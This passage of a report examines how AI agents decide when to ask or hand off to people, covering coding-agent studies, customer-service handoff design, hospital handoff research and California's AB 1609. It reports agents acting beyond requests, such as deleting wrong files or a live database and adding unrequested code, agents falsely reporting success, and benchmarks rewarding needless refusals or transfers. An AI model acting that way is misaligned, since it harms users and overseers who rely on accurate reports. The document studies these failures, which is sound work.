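Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the X-ray folder case in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They gave agents 69 routine maintenance jobs, many of them deletions, and worded each request in 32 ways. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and whether a mistake would affect a contained area or a shared system. The agents worked with confirmation switched off.

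When the request named one exact object, agents that acted did so safely 68% of the time. That figure fell to 9% when the request used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", and in three-quarters of those runs the agents changed the wrong thing. They usually had the skill to do the job, but they picked a plausible object and carried on.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). They also asked no more consistently about dangerous actions than about harmless ones, probably because danger alone doesn't suggest a question. An agent unsure which of three folders to use can easily ask which one, but knowing that an action can't be undone doesn't give it a specific question to ask.

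The models were small or cheap (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4), so the rates may not apply to today's best models. The effect of the harness is probably more durable. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user questions in 32% of runs in its own company's harness and 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect the first harness has a more prominent tool for asking the user, but they didn't test this.

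### When the user can't read the result

The surgery's manager can open the folder and look, but someone who uses AI to build software may have no equivalent way to check. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) studied 18 published accounts by people who had tried to correct an AI system's output. Thirteen of the accounts were about generating code.

One beginner rebuilt her application three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken. The first rebuild came after the tool, unasked, added a second login system alongside the existing one. She had the tool's whole reply in front of her but couldn't make a third-position repair, in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding revealed by the other's reply.

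Help from other people sometimes failed for the same reason. A graphic designer with no coding knowledge showed her application to developer friends. One told her to use descriptive class names, and when she passed this on to the tool, it worked. Another comment, that the styling was "inlined", didn't help her because she couldn't tell where the problem was. Sato calls this an integration bottleneck, where a person receives help but can't turn it into an action.

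Users can sometimes detect a fault without reading the code. One man who understood very little of his code saw fractions when he ran the program and realized that the tool had dropped his rule about storing money as whole numbers. Reading the code also doesn't guarantee efficient repair. A development manager sent nine messages in a row about one fault, and only one contained anything new.

Only two of the cases clearly show the bottleneck, and both rely on what the users later wrote about themselves. Sato presents the bottleneck as a candidate for further study. Sato also tested whether Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 would drop a rule about storing money while making an unrelated change. They kept the rule in all 15 conclusive trials, but these involved one short file and only four turns.

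An agent should probably report its work in terms the user can check. The manager can't check "I optimized the folder", but she can spot the mistake in "I deleted 600 files, including these X-rays of Mrs Hill from 2019", though too late to prevent it. If the user still can't assess the result, asking her "Does this look right?" isn't a real check, and the agent should suggest showing the work to someone who can assess it.

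### Checkpoints and too many questions

An agent can also ask too many questions. The user then has to stay nearby, which defeats the purpose of handing over the job. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that excess questions can waste people's effort without improving the result, partly because irrelevant answers clutter the information the agent works from. The number of questions doesn't reliably show whether an agent is asking too much. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that ask at similar rates can differ substantially in how well they judge when a question is needed. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-asker because it asked in 52% of sessions. That label seems unfair because every session had something missing, although some of the gaps were harmless.

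Permission prompts are the most familiar form of over-asking. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of these prompts. Most of those actions may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that people approve carelessly. But someone who has just approved fifty harmless commands will find it harder to notice a harmful one.

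Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. It opposes rules requiring people to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It argues that what matters is whether a person can see what the agent is doing and step in. Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but the behaviour of its experienced users fits the argument.

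A common proposal is to put checkpoints only before steps that the agent can't undo. In nearly a million actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents, about 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Claude's classification. At that rate, an agent would stop to ask one or two questions in a 200-step job, whereas approving every step at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes.

The agent can decide whether to ask a question in the same way it decides whether to make another repair attempt. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it has misread "clean up", and that losing the X-rays would mean ten hours of extra work. The expected loss is 30 minutes, so a two-minute question is worth asking. If the agent moves the files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, putting them back takes ten minutes and the expected loss is half a minute. It can then carry on without asking, as it often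 can when a step is reversible.

Ji and colleagues' agents barely reacted to the stakes, so an agent's own judgement is a weak basis for deciding when to trigger a checkpoint. The researchers suggest that the harness should require confirmation for broad or irreversible actions, and that the operating system should be able to block those actions if the harness fails. They describe the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted a company's live database and its backups.

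The wording of the checkpoint also affects whether the manager can catch a misunderstanding. If the agent shows her a delete command and requests permission to run it, she may not be able to read the command. The agent can instead check that it understood her request by asking, "I'm about to delete 600 older files and keep the newest of each. Is that what you meant by cleaning up?" She can then answer, "No, just sort them."

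Checkpoints of this kind don't catch every misreading. An agent could spend three hours sorting the X-rays by date instead of by patient without reaching a checkpoint, because every step is reversible. So it also needs to confirm the goal at the start. If the manager doesn't answer, it can do the work that both readings require, such as listing which files are true duplicates.

### Transfer as one of the agent's tools

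In customer service, an agent may need help from a member of staff because the customer can't supply what it lacks, such as the authority to make an exception. The best-known tests that let an agent hand a customer over to staff are the tau-bench family, which began with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In *τ-bench*, a language model plays an airline passenger or online shopper, and the agent serves them. The agent has a written policy, tools for reading and changing the company's records, and a tool for transferring the customer to a human. *J-tau* (2026) describes a later telecom version in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must talk them through using their phone as well.

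The original test scores each conversation as 1 or 0:

*score* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

The first term is 1 if the final database matches the correct one exactly, and the second is 1 if the agent told the customer everything required. A transfer doesn't change the database, so the score depends only on what else the agent did or didn't do. This gives the results below, assuming the agent gave any required information.

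| Correct outcome | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Change the booking | Transfers without changing it | 0 |
| Refuse, and change nothing | Transfers unnecessarily | 1 |
| Transfer, and change nothing | Refuses and never transfers | 1 |
| Transfer, and change nothing | Makes a forbidden change | 0 |

The two middle rows show mistakes that receive full marks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) exposed the underlying weakness with an agent that did nothing. The agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, had passed 35%.

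Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single try, but fewer than 25% on all eight tries. The results are old, but the measure is still useful for handoff because staff can't plan around an agent that transfers a request one day and refuses it the next.

The problem with refusals persists. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a November study of the successor tau2-bench, notes that many tasks call for a refusal, and that these are the tasks where scoring the outcome gives a different result from scoring the behaviour.

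Researchers who use these tests have treated transfers in incompatible ways. *UniACE* (2026) instructs its automated judge to count a transfer as rejecting the customer. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) accepts a transfer as a resolution only when the task needs something outside the agent's control, not when the agent couldn't find the answer. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) lists "premature or looping human transfer" as a type of failure. This category covers agents that transfer a request they could have completed or refused, and agents that keep invoking the transfer until the customer is trapped.

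An example in *XYEval* (2026) shows why the choice matters. A customer demands compensation for a flight that has already landed. The agent checks the booking, finds that the policy forbids a refund, and says so. The customer insists on a supervisor, and the agent transfers the call. *XYEval* treats this as giving in to an aggressive user. The transfer would probably pass under the original formula, since the agent was right to change nothing. A company might also see nothing wrong with the transfer, because the customer explicitly asked for a person.

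A better test would score the transfer separately from the database. It would check whether the policy called for a transfer, whether the customer had asked for one, and whether the agent made it before wasting the customer's time. It would also check what the agent told the member of staff, because the original formula gives an agent that says nothing the same score as one that explains the whole case.

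## How should the handoff itself be carried out?

After an agent decides to hand off, the caller may still hang up before a person answers, or have to start over with the person who does. Emergency dispatchers face the first problem whenever they transfer a call, and doctors face a version of the second whenever they change shifts.

### How dispatchers keep callers on the line

Kevoe-Feldman and Pomerantz (2018), in *Critical timing of actions for transferring 911 calls*, studied a centre that answers American emergency calls from mobile phones and transfers callers to a second dispatcher. By the time of the transfer, callers have said what is wrong and where, which is normally all an emergency call requires of them. They may therefore think the call is over, and the natural next step is to say thank you and hang up.

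Dispatchers prevent this by telling the caller what to do and what will happen next. For example, a dispatcher might say, "Stay on the line. I'm connecting you to the county dispatcher, who'll ask for the address again."

Kevoe-Feldman and Pomerantz found that dispatchers time these two actions precisely. Presumably they try to say "stay on the line" after the caller has finished explaining the emergency but before the caller begins to say goodbye. An agent should therefore let the caller finish explaining, then announce the transfer before it says anything that sounds like an ending, such as "Thank you for calling."

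In the Dallas call, Larry Boff heard repeated questions as a refusal to help. The warning about the address in the invented example also makes that reaction less likely, because the caller expects to be asked again.

### Callers who need a different service

Some callers need help that the service they have reached doesn't normally give. Kevoe-Feldman and Iversen (2022), in *Approaching Institutional Boundaries*, compared suicidal people's calls to 911 in the United States with calls to a suicide helpline in Sweden. Emergency call-takers gather the information they need to send police, firefighters or an ambulance, while the helpline lets people talk through their problems. But a 911 caller may need emotional support before giving a location, and a helpline call-taker may sense that a caller needs an ambulance.

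In some calls, the call-taker stuck to the usual routine when the caller needed something else, which Kevoe-Feldman and Iversen describe as missed opportunities. In others, call-takers did part of the other service's job. Emergency call-takers attended to how the caller was feeling, and helpline call-takers found out where the caller was.

An agent that answers calls for a bank or a surgery is even further from its usual work when a caller mentions suicide. If it recites a helpline number and ends the conversation, it is sticking to its routine. It should instead bring in someone qualified quickly. Until that person joins, it should probably respond to what the caller said, ask where the caller is, and keep talking. This is an inference from calls between people, which don't show that an AI agent can give emotional support well.

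### The steps of a transfer

An ordinary transfer has five steps, each guarding against a different kind of trouble. Their order is a design inference. The example continues the call in which the dental surgery's agent twice offered the wrong Friday.

| Step | What the caller might hear | Trouble it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Say that a transfer is happening, and why | "I keep getting the date wrong, so I'm putting you through to Priya at reception." | The caller takes the transfer for a refusal |
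| Keep the caller on the line | "Please don't hang up." | The caller thinks the call is over |
| Give the expected wait | "There's one person ahead of you, so it may be about five minutes. She can ring you back if you prefer." | The caller takes silence for a dropped line, or gives up |
| Pass on a summary | Nothing, or "I'm sending her what you've told me." | The caller has to explain everything again |
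| Have the receiving person check it with the caller | "You'd like Friday the twentieth, is that right?" | A mistake in the summary becomes a silent misunderstanding |

The AI should give a specific reason for the handoff. "I can't approve a refund this large" implies that somebody else can, whereas "Let me transfer you" leaves the caller to guess why. The reason also shouldn't blame the caller, as "I'm having trouble understanding you" may seem to do.

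The agent should stay on the line until the person taking over has spoken to the caller. Unlike a human call-taker, an AI agent can do this with almost no delay to other callers. If nobody answers, the agent can arrange a callback. It should speak from time to time during the wait, since callers to the Russian municipal chatbot took four seconds of silence to mean that something was wrong.

When the receptionist answers, she should give her name. Callers simplify their speech for a machine, and they need to know that they can now talk normally.

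### What to say about the wait

Two sets of experiments support telling customers how long they will wait. *Tell Me More* (2020) compared three ways of passing a chat from a chatbot to a person in a laboratory study of 28 people. One gave the waiting time and the customer's place in the queue, one filled the wait, and one did neither. Participants' reports of the wait and the service suggest giving as much information as possible, and filling the wait could improve satisfaction further. With so few participants, this is modest evidence.

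In online experiments, Kagan and colleagues found that people chose a chatbot more often when they knew the average wait for that channel. A company could therefore tell customers the wait before they choose a channel, as well as at the transfer.

An average can be misleading, though. In the earlier example of one person answering eight calls an hour, the average wait was 24 minutes, but the same queueing formula implies that one caller in five gets through immediately and about one in six waits more than 48 minutes. The number of people ahead of the caller is a better guide because it describes the queue that caller is in. The agent should update the estimate if the queue moves slowly, since a caller who has already lost patience with the agent won't welcome another wrong answer.

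### What the summary should hold

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three products that already pass information to the person taking over. Microsoft's Copilot Studio can send the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole history in the same email thread. The paper found no step in any of the three that checks whether the person understood what they received.

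*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes a fuller package that contains the complete log, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task when it failed, and an explanation of what the agent was trying to do and what triggered the handoff. The aim is that customers never have to repeat themselves, but the package alone can't be expected to achieve this, because a receptionist with a caller waiting has no time to read a complete log. The log is a useful backup, but she also needs something she can read in half a minute.

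People don't automatically know what to put in a short summary. In Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, 30 doctors in Geneva each handed over six patients to a colleague after a simulated shift. Three senior doctors had agreed on what each handover should contain. On average, participants passed on only 52% of it, and 63% of what they said wasn't on the senior doctors' list. More experienced participants did no better.

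The experts' list was a matter of judgement, and the person receiving a handoff may have a different one. In *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs*, nurses said that some colleagues gave irrelevant detail and others asked about things the nurses thought unimportant. They found handoffs most useful when the focus was on problems and what to expect next. A company should therefore ask its staff what they need before it designs the summary, and again after they have used it.

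Here is a sample summary for the dental call:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Needed now | Move a check-up. The caller hasn't mentioned pain, and the agent didn't ask. |
| Request in the caller's words | "Can I move my check-up to Friday? I've got to take my mum to hospital on the Wednesday." Later: "No, the twentieth." |
| Confirmed | The caller's name and date of birth match the record. The check-up is on Wednesday the 18th at 10:00. |
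| Inferred, not checked | He may want a morning appointment, because his present one is in the morning. |
| Tried | The agent offered Friday the 13th twice. It has changed nothing in the diary. |
| Where understanding broke down | The agent took "Friday" to mean the 13th and offered it again after he corrected it. |
| Promised | He keeps his present appointment until he has a new one. |
| Check first | "You'd like to move to Friday the twentieth, is that right?" |

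The caller's own words let the receptionist check the agent's interpretation. If the agent had written only "Caller wants an appointment on Friday the 13th", it would have passed its misunderstanding on to the receptionist. The quotation also includes the hospital visit, which the agent didn't need but which explains to the receptionist why Wednesday won't work if the twentieth is full.

Separating confirmed details from inferred ones lets the person taking over see which she can rely on. Otherwise, the agent's guess about mornings would look as reliable as the date of birth, and she might not offer an afternoon. With the description of the breakdown, she knows not to offer the thirteenth a third time.

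### Errors in machine-written summaries

Direct evidence on how often such summaries mislead staff is hard to find. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) examines a related risk in handoffs between AI agents, where a fact is passed on without the limits on its use. In a customer service call, "Ring my daughter only in an emergency" might be recorded as just a second contact number. The study covers 36 scenarios, mostly involving a summary or a report. It compares freely written summaries with four alternatives: a shorter summary, an instruction to keep the limits, a template with separate sections, and a form with a field for each kind of information. Separate fields seem sensible for human readers too, but a person might notice an odd omission that another agent would miss, or overlook a field that the agent would use.

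Other errors are predictable from how agents fail in conversation. An agent that has misunderstood a caller and hasn't detected the mistake will probably repeat it in the summary. An agent that falsely reports success to a customer, as some did in Advani's simulations, may well report the same thing to staff. The software should therefore fill in facts such as bookings and payments from the company's records, and leave the agent to summarize only what was said.

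Small error rates also add up, so somebody should check even a good summary. In a hypothetical case where each summary makes eight statements, each statement has a 97% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, more than one summary in five will contain a mistake.

### What hospitals have learned

The strongest evidence that structured handoffs help comes from I-PASS, a programme for doctors in training who hand over patients at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (including plans for what might go wrong), and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over repeats the main points back.

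In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer and colleagues (2014) tested the programme in nine children's hospital units in the United States and Canada. They compared six months before its introduction with the same calendar months afterwards. Research nurses searched medical records, incident reports and staff reports for errors. Two doctors then classified each error without knowing which period it came from.

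| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 5,516 | 5,224 |
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handoffs took about the same time. Harm that no handoff could have prevented hardly changed, which suggests the hospitals weren't simply treating easier cases. Doctors also repeated the information back more often at all nine hospitals.

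The study had no comparison group, so Starmer and colleagues can't be certain that the programme caused the improvement. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and two of the other three recorded somewhat higher rates than before. The hospital with the largest drop went from 54.0 errors per 100 admissions to 29.8, and without it the overall reduction would be about 17%. Medication errors, which made up nearly half of the total at the start, barely changed.

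Better handoffs don't always produce measurably better results for patients. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of the nine elements they targeted were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and several complications showed no statistically significant change. These outcomes have many causes besides poor handoffs, so an effect would be hard to detect.

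I-PASS also included a two-hour workshop, role play, observation by senior doctors, and a campaign with posters and a logo, and the study can't separate their effects. Much of that effort went into getting busy people to follow a structure. An AI agent can fill in the same headings every time without a workshop, but the person receiving the summary still needs training to check it. In Geneva, all 30 doctors asked questions about the handoff they received, but only one summarized it back, and only for one patient.

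The order of the headings should carry over too. I-PASS begins with how ill the patient is, because that determines how quickly the next doctor must act. In Geneva, 97% of the handoffs began with the patient's history instead, and more than half left out what might go wrong. The sample summary begins with what the caller needs now, so that the person taking over can tell how quickly to act.

### Checking the summary with the caller

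A company shouldn't copy the read-back step of I-PASS directly. A doctor can check that they heard the information correctly by reading it back to a colleague. But if the receptionist read the summary back to the agent, they might both agree on the wrong Friday. She needs to check it with the caller, because only he knows what he wanted.

Patients can play a similar part in hospitals. *Investigating the Scope of Resident Patient Care Handoffs within Neurosurgery* cites an Australian study of ten patients whose nurses included them in bedside handoffs. The patients felt more involved and able to help keep the information accurate. Ten patients' impressions are weak evidence, but the reasoning applies at least as well to callers, since they supplied most of what the agent knows about the problem.

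The receptionist's first question should check that she has understood the request. "How can I help?" makes the caller repeat the whole request, as if nobody had listened. "I've read the notes" saves time but gives him nothing to correct. If she says "You'd like to move to Friday the twentieth, is that right?", he can confirm with one word or give the right date. The Perth call-taker who said "So you can't wake up your husband" got a confirmation just as quickly.

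The employee who takes over the call shouldn't read out all eight parts of the summary, because a caller who has already spent several minutes with the AI agent may let a small mistake pass to get to the end. She only needs to check whatever caused trouble earlier and anything that would have serious consequences if it were wrong. For example, before a bank employee sends a replacement card, the address is worth checking even if the AI agent had no trouble with it.

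### What happens after a person takes over

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports the largest field experiment on people taking over from an AI agent. Alibaba randomly chose 302 customer service workers to supervise an agent for 17 days in August 2024, while another 345 worked without it. The agent handled only standard problems, which made up less than a tenth of the chats. Workers took over a chat when monitoring software flagged it or when they decided to step in.

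With the agent, chats were shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem. But ratings were substantially lower for the kinds of chat that the agent could take. Workers generally preserved the quality of service when they took over because the software had flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability, but takeovers helped less when it had flagged a frustrated customer.

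Quality fell partly because workers put less effort into helping frustrated customers. They sent fewer messages, contributed a smaller share of the conversation, and were less active in asking for information and offering solutions. When workers stepped in on their own judgement, often before the customer had become upset, they kept up more of their effort and quality fell less.

The experiment randomized which workers had the agent, but not which customers became frustrated. Those customers may have had harder problems, so the experiment doesn't prove that frustration caused the poor results. Only 17% of chats received a rating. Each chat also had a supervising worker from the start, so customers didn't have to queue for someone new. A company whose customers do have to queue might see worse results.

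These findings suggest that the agent's summary should explain why a customer is upset. "Has asked for this refund three times, and the agent gave two different answers" shows the receiving person what needs fixing, while "Angry customer" only prepares them for an unpleasant conversation. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't test the wording of summaries. The summary should also mention any earlier contacts the company has on record, because in 43% of Alibaba's chats the customer came back about the same issue within a week.

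Handoffs also change the work of the staff who receive them. At Alibaba, workers with the agent paid more attention to the chats it couldn't take, leaving them less often and for less time. This benefit came with a role that mixed supervision with ordinary chats. According to the study, workers who only supervised might become emotionally exhausted and lose their skills. A company that sends staff only the agent's failures would run a similar risk.

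Pay may also matter. Alibaba's workers earned a quality bonus on the chats that the agent couldn't take, but their pay for the others appears to have depended only on the number of chats. Pay can't explain why they tried less hard with frustrated customers than with technical problems, since it was the same for both. But they had little financial reason to spend longer on a difficult takeover. A company that wants staff to check the summary and repair what went wrong should set targets that allow time for this.

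## What must happen when someone asks for a human?

When a caller says "Can I speak to a person?", the agent should start the transfer. The caller has said what they want, so the agent doesn't have to infer it. Many automated systems instead reply with something like "I can help with that. What's the problem?", even though the caller has just declined automated help.

The law has begun to limit this. A California act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 gives customers of large companies a way to reach a person. An EU directive has done the same since June 2026 for people buying financial services at a distance.

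### What the containment rate rewards

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company's AI agent and 200 of them ask for a person. If the agent transfers all 200 and handles the rest itself, the containment rate (the share of customers who never reach a person) is 80%. Now suppose the agent tries again to solve the problem whenever a customer asks for a person. It solves 40 of the problems, 60 customers give up, and 100 insist and get through. The containment rate rises to 90%, but six of the ten extra points come from customers who gave up without a solution.

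The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) points out that the company also saves on wages, while the customer loses time and gets frustrated. Vasili Triant, who runs the contact-centre software company UJET, told Restaurant Dive that "deflection-first" strategies, which prioritise keeping customers away from staff, have dominated customer service for years. Triant sells a competing approach, but his description fits companies' incentives.

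Pricing can also discourage handoff. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), the software company Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Its clients don't pay for an agent's failed attempt, but Zendesk earns nothing when its agent hands over a conversation, which could be a reason to make handoff harder. Some tests of agents also reward resisting requests for a human. *XYEval*, for example, treats transferring a customer who insists on a supervisor as giving in.

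Most evidence on how companies handle these requests comes from complaints and surveys. Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the California act, told the Senate committee that automated systems repeat scripted responses or disconnect calls without solving anything, but he gave no figures. The committee also cites a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. AI agents have improved a lot since 2024, so people may answer differently today.

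Two companies have publicly changed their minds about staffing after introducing AI customer service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. It kept the assistant, but in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality and that Klarna was hiring so customers could always reach a person. That August, Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 redundancies it had linked to a new voice bot, after the staff's union said calls were increasing. Neither case shows how many customers had asked for a person and failed to get one.

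### California's Assembly Bill 1609

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, as reported in *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). The final text, available in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers any business that provides goods and services to customers and has more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. The dental surgery in the earlier examples would be far too small to be covered. The duty to provide a person also applies to ordinary telephone menus, so a company can't avoid the act by removing its chatbot.

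The act protects people who live in California, judged by the address on their account. It also counts service to "prospective" customers as customer service, but it is unclear how someone without an account would prove where they live. The act does not cover free services, including free versions of paid services.

A covered company may not present a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would probably be misled, the company must also clearly disclose, in the medium the customer is using, that the chatbot is artificial. On a telephone call, this presumably means saying so aloud.

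During business hours, the company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every channel where it offers customer service. Ordinary commands, menu choices or spoken requests are enough. What happens next depends on the situation:

| Situation | What the company must make a good-faith effort to do |
|---|---|
| A customer asks for a person | Connect them within 15 minutes, or give a specific appointment within one business day |
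| A customer asks a pharmacy for a person | The same, or return the call within one business hour |
| A person has already answered | Keep each later wait to 15 minutes, and all waits to an hour in total |
| A customer writes by email or web form, or leaves a voicemail | No 15-minute limit |

The appointment is an alternative to the 15 minutes from the start, not only after the company misses them, so a customer who asks on Friday afternoon could get a call on Monday. That delay is fine for a question about a bill but much less acceptable for someone stranded at an airport.

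Only public prosecutors can enforce the act. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. It is unclear from the text whether every missed request is a separate violation. If it is, 1,000 missed requests could cost a company almost $10 million. But a company meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the company's system was poor, not just that the wait was long.

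Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, supports the act but points to weaknesses in its enforcement. Customers can't sue, and those who record their calls as evidence may break a state law that requires both parties' consent. Doctorow also objects that the act exempts some of the worst offenders, including hospitals, credit reporting agencies, phone companies and utilities. "Utilities" is too broad, because the act exempts telecommunications and water services that comply with their regulator's own rules but doesn't mention gas or electricity suppliers.

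An earlier California law, AB 578, uses a different trigger for the handoff. It has applied to food delivery platforms since 1 January 2026 (Roche, 2026, *California Introduces Consumer Law to Increase Customer Expectations in Food Delivery Services*). According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a platform may use an automated system but must promptly connect the customer to a person if that system can't address the problem.

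Business groups wanted a similar condition in AB 1609. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked legislators in June to apply the duty only if the chatbot was "unable to address the customer's concerns". The final act has no such condition, and this is the better rule because it lets the customer decide whether the chatbot has failed. In Advani's simulations, both the agents and the models judging them often counted failures as successes.

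### The European rules

EU law has long required sellers to be reachable by consumers, but it hasn't explicitly required that a person answer. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 requires online sellers to give contact details that let consumers get in touch quickly and communicate efficiently. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2019, in a German consumer federation's case against Amazon, that a seller didn't have to set up a telephone line if it offered other direct and effective means of contact, such as an online chat or a callback. A later amendment made a telephone number and email address compulsory. The ruling doesn't settle whether a chatbot with no human behind it is an effective means of contact.

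The right to speak to a human, reported in July 2026, comes from Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold at a distance, such as online or by telephone. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, overstates its scope by calling it a right for "shoppers". The Irish Examiner's *You now have a new legal right to speak to a human* correctly limits it to people buying financial products.

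Ireland had just written the directive into national law. Matheson's *Ireland's new distance financial services rules* dates the signing of the Irish regulations to 30 June 2026, while Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* gives 3 July. Both dates are late, since countries had to pass their laws by 19 December 2025 and apply them from 19 June 2026.

The text from the Council of the EU gives consumers a right "to request and to obtain human intervention" when a seller uses online tools such as chatbots. The right is unconditional before the contract, but afterwards it applies only "in justified cases". The directive's introduction suggests that these could include a renewal, serious difficulties, or a need to have the terms explained. It also says that help before the contract should be free and available during business hours. The person helping must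 use the same language as the written information the consumer received.

Unlike California's law, the directive sets no time limit. But it requires the seller to prove that it met the rules on explaining the contract, while California leaves the burden of proof with the prosecutor.

The directive protects consumers at the point of purchase because they may commit to something they don't understand. The right to a human is much less certain for a customer disputing a charge two years later. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* notes that the EU's Consumer Credit Directive also guarantees human intervention. As of June 2025, no general right existed across all industries, and it was unclear whether the European Commission would propose one, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025).

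### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Companies often build their agents on models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists protections that a business using the model can't switch off. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should also point them to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

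OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, says that a model should either help as well as it can or make clear that it is declining all or part of the request. It doesn't have to explain why. In conversations about suicide or self-harm, the model should provide crisis resources and encourage the user to seek help.

These rules apply when the agent can't or won't help, whether or not the user has asked for a person. They also cover small businesses that AB 1609 leaves out. But a model can refer a customer to a person only if the business employs one and gives the model a way to connect the call. "I can't change that booking here" is honest, but it leaves the customer stuck if the company has no other channel. The documents state what the developers intend, and an agent may behave differently after a business adds its own instructions.

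### People who never ask

A right that depends on a request doesn't help people who don't know they can ask, like the silent caller in Korbut's study who saw no way to reach an operator. The June version of AB 1609 would have required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" way to ask for a person. The final act requires only a simple one. A company could apparently comply with an agent that recognizes the word "representative" but never tells callers they can say it.

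Other customers leave without asking for a human, like those who dropped the topic when they got stuck with a bank's chatbot. Under AB 1609, these customers have made no request, so the 15-minute period never starts.

The rules miss silent misunderstandings for a different reason. A caller who wrongly thinks the agent has booked the right Friday has no reason to ask for a person. AB 578 comes closer to covering this case because the automated system has failed, but the platform can't act on a failure that neither side has noticed.

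Reaching a person may not be enough either. AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support for the company, but it doesn't require the agent to have the authority to solve the problem or to know what the customer has already told the chatbot. CalChamber asked whether connecting a customer to any representative would count, or only to one with the right skills, and the final text doesn't directly specify. The limits on later waits offer some protection against endless transfers, but a company could still comply by quickly connecting customers to someone who asks "How can I help?" and then repeats the chatbot's refusal, much as the fire captain in Dallas repeated the nurse's questions.

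Companies could close part of this gap by changing what they measure. In the example with 200 requests, the containment rate rose from 80% to 90%, while the share of customers who reached a person after asking for one fell from 100% to 50%. The second figure makes the problem clear. A manager should also know how long those customers waited, how many hung up before reaching anyone, and how many came back within a week. AB 1609 doesn't require companies to collect or publish any of these figures.

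### Businesses' objections

CalChamber argues that fixed time limits push staff to value speed over care, make it harder to put urgent calls first, and might force companies to staff for peak demand at all times. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) made a similar case against an earlier draft, which gave companies five minutes. Legislators then raised the limit to 15 minutes and added the appointment.

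How hard it is to meet the 15-minute limit depends on the size of the team. When one employee answers eight six-minute calls an hour, as in the earlier queueing example, about half of the callers wait more than 15 minutes. If ten employees share 80 such calls an hour, each is just as busy, but only about 3 callers in 1,000 wait that long. Companies with $500 million in revenue can usually pool their staff like this, so on a normal day the limit isn't hard to meet.

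Those ten employees can handle at most 100 calls an hour, however, so if a surge brings 110 an hour, the queue grows until the surge ends. The appointment option solves much of this problem by moving calls to a quieter time. CalChamber wanted to allow up to 48 hours for these appointments, which would have given companies more flexibility but made customers wait longer. The act also excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and unforeseen circumstances outside the company's control.

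InternetWorks, a trade group that the Senate committee quotes, argued that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger expensive duties to all of them, and that companies would switch to static help pages instead. The final act largely removes that incentive, since covered companies must provide a person whether or not they have a chatbot. The group also objected to compulsory telephone support. The act doesn't require a company without a telephone service to start one, as long as customers can promptly reach a person another way, such as live chat.

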